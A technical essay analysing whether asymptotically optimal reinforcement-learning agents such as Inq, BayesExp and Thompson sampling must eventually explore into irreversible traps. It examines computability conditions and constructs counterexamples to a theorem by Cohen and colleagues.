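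For the covered button, two worlds are enough to doom the machine. In both, each press has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the machine. In the ordinary world, a press otherwise does nothing. In the second world, each press also has a 30 per cent chance of leading to heaven, so the best policy is to keep pressing until the machine either breaks or reaches heaven. That policy is worth 0.57.

Suppose the agent is in the ordinary world and has pressed 20 times without effect. The evidence against the second world is then about 2,000 to 1. But an agent that gives up after 20 such presses would also give up in the second world in about one run in 5,500, which the guarantee rules out. The same holds for any other number of presses. Because all presses are alike, the agent can become as confident as it likes that the button is useless, but if it is strongly optimal, it still has to keep pressing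 until the machine breaks.

Sunehag and Hutter's agent for random worlds does stop pressing the button, because they accept a small chance that their guarantee fails. The agent permanently drops a world once the history is less than $z$ times as likely in that world as in the best-fitting one. For a class of $N$ worlds, the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-z(N-1)$. With these two worlds and $z = 0.001$, that is 99.9 per cent, and the agent presses the button at most 19 times. In the ordinary world, the machine has about a 38 per cent chance of surviving those presses. That chance would be zero if the guarantee had to hold with probability 1.

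If the class of possible worlds contains every computable world, the agent has to keep trying every computable course of action in every decidable context that keeps recurring. Pulling a bandit arm is a special case of such a course of action.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues use essentially the same pair of environments that Leike took from Hutter, under the name "Heaven or Hell", to show why an agent needs some further assumption. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. It could miss the high reward by avoiding an untried action, or get low reward forever by trying it.

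Choosing at random doesn't help much. If the agent takes the first action with probability $p$, its expected regret after $m$ steps is $pm$ in one world and $(1-p)m$ in the other, so it is at least $m/2$ in at least one of them. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), the paper that introduced Inq, grants that nobody can guarantee bounded regret across worlds with different traps. It defends asymptotic optimality by arguing that we can still ask a learner to make the best of whatever situation it ends up in.

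In the example, the agent has to choose at once, so the outcome isn't due to the guarantee. That changes if the agent can also wait, receiving a reward of 1/2 per step and keeping both options open. Waiting forever would yield only half the attainable value in both worlds, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually take one of the two actions. Nothing it sees while waiting distinguishes the worlds, so it takes the first action with the same probability $p$ in both. It ends up in hell with probability $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other. In at least one of them, then, satisfying the guarantee means giving up a safe reward for at least a 50 per cent chance of ruin.

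Plaut and colleagues group the ways to avoid the problem by what they assume: that all errors are recoverable, that the agent has enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe, or that it can get outside help. They say their own agent also faces the problem and relies on its mentor.

### Worlds that allow recovery

Most researchers assume that errors are recoverable. In Leike's formal version of the assumption, an environment $\mu$ is recoverable if

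$$\sup_{\pi}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0 .$$

The first term is the expected value available at step $t$ to an agent that has behaved optimally from the start, and the second is the value available to one that has followed $\pi$. The difference must vanish even for the worst $\pi$.

Asymptotic optimality is a much more useful guarantee in such an environment. Leike calls an agent asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected gap between its value and the best attainable value goes to 0. He proves that such an agent's regret in this environment is *sublinear*, meaning that its average regret per step goes to 0. The result also covers strongly optimal agents, since they are asymptotically optimal in mean too. The agent may still have to keep trying things, but this no longer reduces its lifetime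 reward by a fixed share.

The theorem also needs three conditions on the discount weights. They must all be positive, because losing reward on a step with weight zero doesn't change the agent's value. They must never increase, because otherwise the agent could make the mistakes that lose reward on steps that count for little. And the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon were always half the agent's age, for example, the agent could keep exploring for a fixed share of its life.

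A fixed discount factor satisfies all three conditions but makes recoverability very hard to achieve. Suppose a robot can always get back to its post after straying, but returning takes ten steps without reward. With a factor of 0.9, the robot loses 65 per cent of its attainable value by straying, however old it is, so this world isn't recoverable in Leike's sense even though it contains no trap. Leike suggests weights of $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ instead, which make the horizon grow roughly with the square root of age. The robot then loses about 39 per cent by straying at step 100, 5 per cent at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step 1,000,000.

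Cohen and colleagues object that algorithms built on such an assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false. This is hard to prevent by watching for trouble. On the machine, the agent gets no warning, because a harmless press looks just like a recoverable one. It has a 60 per cent chance of getting through its first ten presses without seeing evidence against the assumption, and on its own it can refute the assumption only by breaking the machine.

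One answer is to train agents only in laboratories where every error is recoverable, so that the assumption is true. Plaut and colleagues reply that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once it is out in the world, and that models often behave unpredictably in such situations. As in Cohen and colleagues' comparison with childhood, training in a recoverable world is useful if the agent can also use what it learns there to judge what not to try elsewhere.

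### The objection from ordinary knowledge

In the forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one reader doubted that the result had much to do with real life. People do explore, the reader wrote, by trying new foods, meeting new people and thinking about new ideas. But they usually have a good idea of what to expect, and they don't wander about looking for cash on the pavement. An agent that must do well in every possible universe has to prepare for the laws of physics changing tomorrow. The reader knew the laws wouldn't change, and so expected to get optimal results without exhaustive exploration.

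Cohen agreed that an optimal policy for the true world exists and that one could follow it, but he said only that the reader was "pretty sure" about the laws of physics. He argued that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force us either to forgo knowledge, and perhaps good policies with it, or to destroy ourselves. His example of the safe choice was slowing down some areas of science because of the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, the idea that some technology we might discover would by default devastate civilisation.

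The two-world machine supports Cohen's reply. Its rules never change, and the agent knows everything about it except whether 30 per cent of presses lead to heaven. Stable physics rules out a button that starts to work on the 101st press, but the agent can't infer from it how a new button works or what a new drug or technology will do. The agent can still have to choose between giving up a possible benefit and running a test that might destroy it.

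People needn't treat every conceivable world as a reason to act. A designer who is "pretty sure" that a world isn't the real one can use that judgment in two ways. The designer can remove the world from the class, but then no evidence will ever bring it back, and the guarantee doesn't cover how the agent does there. Or the designer can keep the world with a small weight and make the agent Bayes-optimal. This gives up the guarantee and makes the agent's decision depend on the prior, which can cause trouble if the prior is bad. If the designer keeps both the world and the guarantee, the agent has to act as though the world's small probability didn't matter.

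### Exploring only where no harm is permanent

In his Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed with the paper that an agent that must never violate a safety constraint while exploring needs a mentor who already satisfies the constraint. But he thought a meaningful kind of safe exploration was still possible. An agent that has learned a good model of the world, and has reason to trust it, can look for situations where it is unsure what will happen but confident that nothing will do permanent harm. Shah gave the example of trying food, which he often does without knowing whether he will like it but quite confident that it won't poison him. He suggested calling this *model-based exploration*, since it is quite different from what reinforcement-learning researchers usually mean by "exploration".

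An agent that explores in this way doesn't have the guarantee over all computable worlds. If it can't be confident that the button is harmless, it never presses it, so it does badly in the world where the button leads to heaven. Shah's proposal is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem. The agent performs poorly in some worlds in exchange for a better chance of survival in others.

That chance depends on what "confident" means. If each new food really has a one-in-a-million chance of being fatal, a person who tries a thousand runs a total risk of about 0.1 per cent. An agent that runs a million experiments at the same risk has a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed, and one that never stops will almost surely be destroyed. To explore forever with a small total risk, an agent has to accept smaller and smaller risks. If it halves the permitted risk with each experiment, the total is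 at most twice the first risk.

The agent also needs a source for its model. People know which foods are poisonous largely because other people have eaten them, and they expect a new variety of apple to be much like the old ones. If the agent allows for every computable world, eating a thousand harmless apples doesn't rule out any effect the next one may have. Shah's agent needs a narrower class of worlds, or a prior that favours worlds in which similar things have similar effects. Plaut and colleagues make an assumption of this kind, but their agent uses it to generalize from what a mentor has shown it, whereas Shah's agent would rely on its own model.

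Experiments could partly settle whether Shah's kind of exploration is good enough. Testers could have an agent estimate the chance that each action it has never taken would cause permanent harm, then try those actions in a simulator they can reset and compare the results with the estimates. If an agent approves only actions it rates at one in a million, but one in a thousand of them actually causes permanent harm, it will last about a thousand experiments on average. The test would have to include situations unlike those the agent learned from, since that is where Plaut and colleagues expect trouble. Even if no trial caused permanent harm, testers would need about three million independent trials to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a million.

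Such a test would not show how much the agent loses by avoiding the other actions. If the agent can approve most of the best options, as with food, it loses little by being cautious, and the reader who trusted ordinary knowledge is nearly right. If some of the best options can be reached only through actions that no available evidence can show to be safe, the agent faces the choice that Cohen described.

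## What the computability conditions rule in and out

An agent with the strong guarantee over all computable worlds has to try every computable policy from every decidable context that keeps recurring. This requirement doesn't cover policies that no program can follow or contexts that no program can check. It does cover the fatal action for ordinary dangers, although it is possible to construct a world where it doesn't.

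### Why the lemma needs the conditions

The proof of the lemma compares the true world with a rival world in which one more try leads to heaven. The guarantee covers the rival world only if it is computable, so a program must be able to compute whether the agent has completed that try.

The condition on policies excludes very little. Any fixed list of actions is computable, however long it is. One policy that isn't computable is "at step $t$, press if program number $t$ eventually stops, and otherwise work". Nobody could carry this out, because Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

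The paper's condition on contexts is worded more weakly than the proof requires. Cohen and colleagues call a context decidable if some machine halts and accepts exactly the histories that belong to it. On a history that doesn't belong, such a machine may run forever. Logicians call such a set *recognisable*, or computably enumerable. They call a set decidable only if some machine always halts and correctly answers yes or no.

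The machine with the covered button shows why the difference matters. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let the context be "program number $t$ eventually stops", where $t$ is the current step. This context is recognisable, because one can run program $t$ and accept if it stops. Consider the rival world in which the agent goes to heaven the first time it reaches for the button in this context. Suppose the agent works for six steps and lifts the cover at step 7. The reward must then be 1 if program 7 eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. A program that could calculate this reward for every step number would solve the halting problem. The rival world is therefore not computable, so the guarantee doesn't cover it and the proof fails.

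The rival world could instead run program 7 in the background and start heaven when the program stops. This version is computable, but heaven may come too late to matter. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prospect of heaven adds less than 0.01 to the value of lifting the cover if program 7 takes 44 steps to stop, and other programs take far longer.

The lemma's conclusion still holds in this example, although its proof fails. Infinitely many programs stop within ten steps, and "program $t$ stops within ten steps" is a decidable context. By the lemma, the agent must reach for the button infinitely often in this narrower context, and therefore in the original one too.

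The same approach works for any recognisable context that depends only on the step number and recurs forever. An algorithm can run the recogniser on all step numbers in parallel and keep each accepted number that is larger than every number kept before. The kept numbers form an infinite decidable set, because the algorithm can check any number by waiting until it keeps that number or a larger one. This can fail if the context also depends on what has happened, because finding the next number may require parts of the history that don't exist yet.

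### When the conditions come free

For many dangers, a suitable context and policy exist automatically. This holds when there are finitely many actions and *percepts* (a percept is an observation together with a reward), the true world is computable, and a program can determine from the history so far whether the agent has been destroyed.

A $k$-step plan specifies the agent's next $k$ actions, where later actions can depend on what it observes along the way. With a lamp that is on or off, a cover that is open or closed, and two possible rewards, the machine has at most eight percepts. A two-step plan then consists of a first action and a response to each of the eight percepts. With two possible actions at each choice, there are $2^9$, or 512, such plans. For each plan, the chance of destruction within two steps is a finite sum of products of computable probabilities, so a program can calculate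 it to any precision.

Let $p_k(h)$ be the highest of these chances over all $k$-step plans after history $h$. The number of 20-step plans is very large, but decidability requires only that the calculation eventually end.

Now suppose that $p_k(h)$ keeps returning to some level $\varepsilon$ or higher. The obvious context, "$p_k(h)$ is at least $\varepsilon$", may not be decidable. A program can confirm that one computable number is larger than another by calculating both precisely enough, but if the two are equal, it may run forever. A lemma in Leike and Hutter (2015), *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, covers such comparisons.

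A margin of error avoids the problem. Let the program calculate an approximation $q$ that is within $\varepsilon/4$ of $p_k(h)$, and let it accept the history if $q$ is at least $3\varepsilon/4$. Then

$$p_k(h) \ge \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; q \ge \tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; p_k(h) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon .$$

The program accepts every history where the chance is at least $\varepsilon$ and none where it is below $\varepsilon/2$. Between those levels it may accept or reject, but it always halts, so the accepted histories form a decidable context. With the cover closed, the most dangerous two-step plan has a 0.05 chance of breaking the machine. With $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the program calculates this chance to within 0.01 and accepts the history if the result is at least 0.03.

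The same calculation finds the plan. If the program approximates each plan's chance to within $\varepsilon/4$ and picks the plan with the highest result, that plan's true chance is at least $\varepsilon/2$. Leike proved a similar result for reward. In a known computable world, a program can compute a policy within any chosen margin of optimal.

A new dangerous position may arise before the agent has finished an earlier plan, and a single policy can't both continue the old plan and start a new one. The program should therefore keep only starting points that are at least $k$ steps apart. Each one rules out at most $k-1$ others, so if there were infinitely many before, infinitely many remain. The policy carries out the plan chosen at the latest starting point and works at all other times. This policy is computable, so destruction is accessible infinitely often in the theorem's sense. The program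 can apply the same test partway through a plan, so it can also recognise the dangerous positions where the agent might otherwise turn back.

Therefore, with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or, for every $k$, the chance of destruction under the most dangerous $k$-step plan goes to 0. The program in this argument needs a complete description of the true world, which neither the agent nor its designer has. But the lemma requires only that such a program exist.

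Cohen and colleagues give a formal definition of destruction that nearly fits these assumptions. A person at a computer reads the history and answers whether the agent seems to have been destroyed, and the agent counts as destroyed once the probability of a yes is above 0.9. If a program could simulate this person, it could calculate the probability to within 0.01, so it could misclassify the agent only when the probability was between 0.89 and 0.91. A definition that refers to the whole future, such as "the reward is 0 forever", doesn't fit, because there may be no finite history that establishes it.

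### A world in which the conditions matter

Suppose the machine has a lever instead of a button. Ordinary work still earns a reward of 1/2. In the background, a program produces an endless list of numbers. If the agent pulls the lever at step $t$, the reward is 0 until the program lists $t$, and then the machine works normally again. If the program never lists $t$, the reward stays at 0 forever. This world is computable even if no program can tell which numbers will never appear, because each step only requires running the listing program a little further and checking whether $t$ has turned up.

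The listing program can be chosen so that the numbers it never lists form an *immune* set, an infinite set with no infinite decidable subset. The logician Emil Post found such a program. It runs all programs that list numbers, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, in parallel. When program $e$ first lists a number greater than $2e$, Post's program lists that number too.

Any infinite decidable set is the output of some program $e$ and contains numbers greater than $2e$, so at least one of its members is listed. But at least half of the numbers from 1 to $2n$ are never listed, because only programs 0 to $n-1$ can contribute numbers up to $2n$.

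Pulling the lever is fatal at exactly the unlisted steps. At least 500 of the first 1,000 steps are fatal, but any program that picks out infinitely many fatal steps also picks out some harmless ones.

The lemma requires the agent to pull the lever infinitely often in every infinite decidable set of steps, as long as the machine keeps returning to operation at those steps. But every such set contains infinitely many harmless steps. If it contained only finitely many, removing them would leave an infinite decidable set of fatal steps. An agent can therefore satisfy the lemma while pulling only at harmless steps.

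Contexts that depend on the history, such as "the machine has just started working again", don't change this. For any decidable context, a program can list all the ways a run could continue with pulls only at harmless steps, because it can list the harmless steps. It can therefore also list the times at which the context could come up in these continuations. If there are infinitely many such times, they can't all be fatal, so the run can continue to a harmless one, where the agent pulls the lever. If there are only finitely many, the context eventually stops recurring.

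One can cycle repeatedly through all decidable contexts to build a run that meets all the lemma's requirements for the lever but contains no fatal pull. The same argument, applied one step at a time, covers longer plans. The lemma alone therefore doesn't rule out a strongly optimal agent behaving this way, though this doesn't prove that one could.

On such a run, a fatal pull doesn't count as accessible infinitely often, because no decidable context reliably leads to one. In the theorem's terms, the agent would therefore be "incapacitated", even though at half or more of all steps a single pull would ruin it. Cohen and colleagues explain inaccessibility as roughly meaning that "no actions can cause the event to happen", which is too strong here. Their more careful explanation, that no *recognisable* opportunities remain, is correct.

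An agent that doesn't know which steps are harmless has no such protection. Suppose it pulls the lever at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ whenever the machine is working. If the machine resumes at step $R$, at least $R$ of the steps between $R$ and $4R$ are fatal, and the next pull has at least about a 1 in 16 chance of falling on one of them. The agent therefore eventually pulls at a fatal step with probability 1.

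The earlier argument doesn't apply to the lever because no program can tell from the history whether the reward has stopped forever or only for a very long time. A light that immediately signalled every fatal pull would make the world uncomputable, because it would have to identify the numbers the program will never list. This exception therefore requires destruction that nobody could reliably confirm even afterwards, unlike that of a robot lying in pieces at the bottom of a cliff. With a discount factor of 0.9, even a non-fatal pull that stops the reward for a million steps is practically as bad as a fatal one.

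### Whether anyone can build such an agent

The lemma's computability conditions apply to the policy, the context and the true world, but not to the agent. The lemma covers even agents that no program could run, because the rival world only has to check what the agent has done, not predict what it will do. This matters because Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic computable agent has even the weak guarantee over all computable worlds.

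The proof takes a deterministic, computable agent and constructs a world that runs the agent's program on the history so far. The reward is 0 if the agent does what the program prescribes and 1 if it does anything else. This world is computable because the agent is. The agent always gets 0, while a policy that always did something different would always get 1. The gap is 1 at every step under any discounting, so its average stays at 1.

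Lattimore and Hutter didn't know whether a program with access to a random number generator could do better, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to their world shows that an agent can't do better if a program can calculate its action probabilities after every history. Suppose there are two actions. The world estimates the probability of each to within 0.05 and gives a reward of 1 only for the action with the lower estimate. The true probability of that action is at most 0.55, so the agent's value is never above 0.55, although the best possible value is 1.

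Strictly speaking, the theorem about destruction doesn't apply to any agent anyone could build. Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent are ideals, like AIXI, when they have to allow for every computable world.

But an agent can be computable and have the guarantee over a smaller class of worlds. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the world in their proof is about as complex as the agent that fails in it. They would expect such worlds to cause trouble in an adversarial setting, or where the environment contains another learning agent, but not in general. Their weakly optimal agent can run on a computer with a random number generator if every world in the class is computable and some program can list them all. No program can list all computable worlds in this way, but one can list all deterministic, finite-state Markov decision processes with rational rewards.

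A machine that always breaks on the first press belongs to this smaller class. Lattimore and Hutter's agent never stops exploring in bursts of random actions, and the bursts grow longer over time. Except for the earliest ones, each burst has at least a 1 in 4 chance of leading to a press within its first two steps. So this agent, which someone could build, breaks the machine with probability 1.

Leike and Hutter looked for an agent that keeps the guarantee over all computable worlds and is as close to computable as possible. They argue that an ideal agent is useless unless it is at least *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of answers that approaches the right one, though nobody may know when it is close. For example, a program can run program 7 and output "never stops" until program 7 stops, then change its output to "stops". The output is eventually right, but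 while it is "never stops", nobody can be sure that it is final.

A limit-computable agent can provably be weakly optimal for all computable worlds if its effective horizon doesn't grow too fast. One such agent is a version of BayesExp that replaces exactly optimal policies with approximations. It explores for one effective horizon whenever the information it could expect to gain exceeds a threshold, which shrinks over time. For a discount factor of 0.9, a threshold of $1/\sqrt{t}$ meets the conditions of the proof. At step 1,000,000, the agent would then explore for 66 steps if it could expect to gain more than 0.001 bits.

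A real machine has to act before its answers settle. If it stops calculating after a fixed time at every step and uses the answer it has, its policy is computable, and Lattimore and Hutter's construction gives a world in which that policy fails. Such an approximation therefore lacks the guarantee over all computable worlds, so the theorem no longer implies that it will enter a trap. Exploration may still lead it into one, as it did for the approximations of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in Cohen and colleagues' gridworld.

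## Agents that are optimal only on average, and actions that take several steps

The lemma about trying everything applies to strongly optimal agents. In a second theorem, Cohen and colleagues claim that weakly optimal agents, which only have to approach optimal performance on average, also end up destroyed or incapacitated if the opportunity for destruction comes up often enough. The proof works for harmful actions that take a single step but has a gap for longer plans. One can construct a weakly optimal agent that never carries out a certain two-step plan, although it could do so at any time.

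### Why a strongly optimal agent has to randomise

The earlier argument that a Bayes-optimal agent can't be strongly optimal extends to every deterministic agent. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, the agent can choose *up*, which always pays 1/2, or *down*, which always pays 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent about to take *down* three times in a row has a value of at most about 0.36, when it could get 0.5 by always taking *up*. A strongly optimal agent can therefore do this only finitely often. If the agent is deterministic, there is a fixed step $T$ after which it never takes *down* three times in a row again.

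Consider a changed world in which, after step $T$, the third *down* in a row pays 1, and so does every later *down*. The agent gets the same rewards as before, so it never detects the change. It earns at most 1/2 per step, although it could start a plan worth 0.81 at any step. For other discount weights, the required number of *downs* is the smallest that covers a quarter of the remaining weight, and the plan is worth at least 1/4 more than the agent earns.

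An agent that randomises can avoid this trap because it has no definite last attempt. A simple schedule isn't enough, however. Suppose an unusual action leads to heaven, but only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent takes this action at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. The chance that it never takes the action at one of the right steps is

$$\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac18\right)\cdots \approx 0.29 .$$

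An agent that explores more often can still miss every opportunity if the opportunities are rarer. If it explores with probability $1/\log_2 t$ at step $t$, it has the same 29 per cent chance of always missing an opportunity that comes up only at steps $2^2$, $2^4$, $2^8$, $2^{16}$ and so on. For any computable schedule in which the probability of exploring goes to 0, there are steps rare enough that the agent could miss them all.

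Opportunities this rare matter only for the strong guarantee. But an agent on the $1/t$ schedule can also lose the weak guarantee if the discovery takes two steps. The probability that the agent explores at both step $t$ and step $t+1$ is $1/(t(t+1))$, and from step 100 onwards these probabilities add up to only 1/100. So from then on, the agent has at least a 99 per cent chance of never exploring twice in a row. If two unusual actions in a row would lead to heaven at any time, an agent that never takes them misses most of the attainable value at nearly every step.

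Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent therefore explores in bursts. It starts a burst at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ and then acts at random for about $\log t$ steps. They also describe how to replace the random choices with a suitable fixed sequence. This means a deterministic agent can have the weak guarantee over deterministic worlds, though it can't have the strong one.

### When exploring takes up too much of the agent's life

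The bursts work for a fixed discount factor because the agent never has to look much further ahead than it did at the start. With the weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, the horizon grows with the agent's age, so at step $t$ a plan that pays off only after another $t$ steps can be worth following. To learn about such a plan, the agent may have to explore from step $t$ to step $2t$.

Lattimore and Hutter show that even a weakly optimal agent cannot do this infinitely often. Suppose *up* gives a reward of 1/2 and *down* gives 1/4. Each time a deterministic agent takes *down* at every step from $t$ to $2t$, its average value over its first $2t$ steps falls at least 1/64 below the optimum. If this happens infinitely often, the average gap does not go to 0, so the agent is not weakly optimal.

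In a second world, every *down* after one more such stretch gives a reward of 1. From any late enough step, taking *down* forever is worth at least 5/8, because half of the weight falls on rewards of at least 1/4 and the other half on rewards of 1. The agent never completes the stretch and never gets more than 1/2. It therefore falls short by at least 1/8 at every late enough step, so its average shortfall doesn't go to zero either.

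This proof covers only deterministic agents, and an agent that randomises could avoid its conclusion. Suppose that on its $k$-th attempt at a long stretch, the agent gives up at each step with a small probability, chosen so that it has a $1/k$ chance of reaching the end. On average it gives up about $1/\ln k$ of the way through, so its expected loss at any moment shrinks to 0. But its chances of reaching the end still add up to infinity, so with probability 1 it completes infinitely many stretches. Lattimore and Hutter's argument therefore doesn't rule out such an agent having the guarantee in every computable world, though this doesn't show that it has it.

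### Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq

The three asymptotically optimal agents from the gridworld experiment all start with a prior over worlds and update it by Bayes' rule, but they explore differently.

Thompson sampling, as described earlier, repeatedly picks a world at random and acts for one effective horizon as if that world were the true one. The true world's weight never goes to 0, so the agent picks it infinitely often and learns what the truly optimal policy earns. If some other world predicts a higher reward, the agent eventually picks that one too and finds that the prediction is false.

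It is less clear which guarantee Thompson sampling gives. Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly optimal. Leike and colleagues proved only optimality in mean, which concerns the expected gap, and left open whether their agent is weakly optimal. Neither property implies the other. Suppose that for each $k$ an agent independently chooses, with probability $1/k$, to explore throughout the steps from $2^k$ to $2^{k+1}$, at a fixed loss per step, and otherwise acts optimally. The expected gap goes to 0, but with probability 1 the agent explores through infinitely many of these periods. When each period ends, it makes up half of the agent's steps so far, so the average gap keeps returning to a fixed positive level. Conversely, the earlier bandit player that pulls the worse lever only at powers of two is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean.

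Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In the earlier example with a safe action and an unrewarded two-step detour, an agent that has taken the first step of the detour should turn back. An agent using Thompson sampling continues, because in any sampled world where the detour is worth starting, it is also worth finishing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's value is at least 0.045 below the optimum halfway through every detour, and it makes infinitely many detours. Leike and colleagues expect that sampling a new world at every step could make the agent strongly optimal, under strong assumptions about discounting.

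BayesExp spends a whole effective horizon gathering information whenever it expects to learn enough. Like Mentee, it has only a finite amount to learn, so these periods become rarer. It may still lose a lot of reward during each period, which is compatible with the weak guarantee but not with the strong one. According to Leike and colleagues, the weak guarantee also requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age.

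Inq's rule for when to explore is nearly the same as Mentee's, but instead of deferring to a mentor, Inq follows the most informative plan of each length, which *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* calls an expedition. Inq doesn't commit to an expedition in advance. It makes a new random choice at every step, so it completes an expedition only if it chooses to continue each time. It chooses a two-step expedition with probability at most 1/12 at each step, so the probability of choosing it at both steps is at most 1/144. Exploring this way is slow, but if an agent committed itself to long expeditions, its value would drop sharply infinitely often. Inq's total probability of exploring goes to 0, and so does the reward it expects to lose by exploring.

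The proof that Inq is strongly optimal requires a bounded effective horizon. For any fixed number of steps, Inq's predictions about every plan of that length become accurate. If the horizon keeps growing, the agent needs accurate predictions about longer and longer plans, and it may not learn fast enough. Inq's designers tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon is strongly optimal for all computable worlds.

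They also compared approximations of the three agents in grids without traps, where each agent had to find a single reward dispenser. On a 10-by-10 grid, Inq did about as well as the other two. On a 20-by-20 grid, it did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling, probably because the agents planned only six steps ahead. When Thompson sampling picked a world with a distant dispenser, no six-step plan reached a reward, so it moved at random, whereas the other two always had unvisited cells to investigate.

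### Whether they try everything even in heaven

Cohen and colleagues don't prove their claim that these three agents try everything even if the No Heaven assumption fails.

For Inq, a proof follows quite easily from results in the earlier paper. Suppose a context keeps recurring but Inq completes some $m$-step plan from it only $n$ times. Take a rival world that matches the true one until the next completed try, then produces an observation and reward that the true world would produce at most about half the time. Until that try, both worlds give the same probability to everything Inq sees, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. With probability 1, the true world's weight stays above some positive level, so the rival's does too.

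Every time the context recurs, the plan offers at least a fixed amount of information, because completing it would help tell the two worlds apart. But the earlier paper proves that the information Inq can expect from any $m$-step plan goes to 0. This is a contradiction, so Inq must complete the plan infinitely often. The argument doesn't depend on how much reward the agent gets, so it also works in heaven. A similar argument probably works for BayesExp.

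Thompson sampling is a more doubtful case because it explores only by following policies that are optimal in some world, as Leike and colleagues point out. Suppose that in one world, ordinary work earns a reward of 1 at every step, and pressing a button only forfeits that step's reward. The agent gives this world probability 1/2. It spreads the other half over worlds numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world $k$, all reward stops forever unless the agent presses the button at step $k$.

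The agent presses at step $k$ only if it has picked world $k$ for the period that includes that step. The ordinary world always keeps its weight, so the probability of world $k$ never exceeds twice its prior. The priors of all the worlds $k$ add up to 1/2, so the expected number of presses over all time is at most 1. Therefore, with probability 1, the agent presses only finitely often.

This agent considers far fewer worlds than the claim covers, so the example doesn't refute it. But it shows that Thompson sampling can stop trying things in heaven, and that the claim for all computable worlds needs a proof.

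### The theorem for weakly optimal agents

To state their second theorem, Cohen and colleagues say that a context $C$ occurs *regularly* if the share of steps at which the agent is in it stays above some positive level in the long run:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{t}\,\#\{k\le t : h_{<k}\in C\} > 0 .$$

An event is *regularly accessible* if it fits the definition of "accessible infinitely often" with a context that occurs regularly. If the true world satisfies No Heaven and the agent is weakly optimal, then, with probability 1, any event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. This theorem depends on a weak version of the lemma about trying everything, which is that such an agent follows every computable policy for any number of steps $m$, infinitely often, from every decidable context that occurs regularly.

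The condition on frequency is necessary. Suppose the agent could lift the cover of the machine's button only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, which gives it 19 chances in the first million steps. Ignoring them all would make almost no difference to its average gap, even if each one offered heaven. On the ordinary machine, however, the cover is closed at nearly every step, so "the cover is closed and the lamp is on" occurs regularly as long as the machine runs.

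The earlier argument for single actions also applies to weakly optimal agents. If the agent stops lifting the cover, it misses heaven at a positive share of all steps in the rival world where one more lift leads there. The average gap then can't go to 0, so the agent isn't weakly optimal.

### Where the proof fails for longer plans

Now suppose the agent lifts the cover infinitely often but presses the button only 100 times. In the rival world where the 101st press leads to heaven, the agent misses heaven whenever the cover is open. A strongly optimal agent cannot behave this way, because the gap would keep returning. A weakly optimal agent may lift the cover more and more rarely, for example only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. These steps make up a vanishing share of all steps, so the average gap can still go to 0.

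Cohen and colleagues overlook this case in their appendix proof. They assume that the agent is regularly one step short of another completed try and derive a contradiction, which shows that the agent can't be in that position regularly. They then conclude that the agent is in that position only finitely often, which is a much stronger claim and doesn't follow.

The induction needs the stronger statement because, when going from $m-1$ steps to $m$, we can assume only that the agent completes the first $m-1$ steps infinitely often, not that it does so regularly. If those steps reduce reward, a weakly optimal agent may even have to take them rarely.

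### An agent that never takes the second step

The proof has a gap, and a counterexample shows that the theorem is false. In the counterexample, the world has no observations and two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.9, and action 1 always gives 0. The discount factor is 0.1, so each step's reward counts a tenth as much as the previous step's. The event is that the agent takes action 1 twice in a row, which we can imagine breaks a machine.

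This world satisfies No Heaven, because the value never exceeds 0.9. The agent can cause the event from any position by taking action 1 twice, so the event is regularly accessible until it happens. According to the theorem, every weakly optimal agent must cause it.

Consider an agent that always takes action 0 straight after action 1. At any other step $t$, it takes action 1 with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$. It continues this way as long as action 0 has always given a reward of 0.9, action 1 has always given a reward of 0, and nothing else has happened. The first time one of these conditions fails, the agent starts Inq afresh and follows it from then on.

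No surprise ever occurs in the world just described. The agent takes action 1 about 2,000 times in the first million steps and infinitely often in total, but never twice in a row.

The remaining step is to show that this agent is weakly optimal in every computable world. In some worlds, or some runs, the agent is eventually surprised and switches to Inq. After a fixed finite history, the rest of a computable world is still computable, and a fixed discount factor discounts future rewards the same way from any starting point. Inq's guarantee therefore applies from the moment of the switch, and the gap goes to 0.

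The other case is a run in which no surprise ever comes. Let $a_t$ be the probability that action 0 would produce a surprise at step $t$ in the world in question, and let $b_t$ be the same for action 1. If an agent keeps facing chances of a surprise that add up to infinity, it gets one with probability 1. So in a run without surprises, apart from a set of runs with probability 0,

$$\sum_t \left[\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\right)a_t + \frac{1}{\sqrt t}\,b_t\right] < \infty ,$$

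where the sum is over the steps at which the agent is free to take either action. The steps straight after action 1 contribute only $a_t$, and those terms have a finite sum too. It follows that $a_t$ goes to 0. It also follows that $b_t$ can exceed any fixed level only at a vanishing share of steps, since otherwise the terms $b_t/\sqrt{t}$ would add up to infinity.

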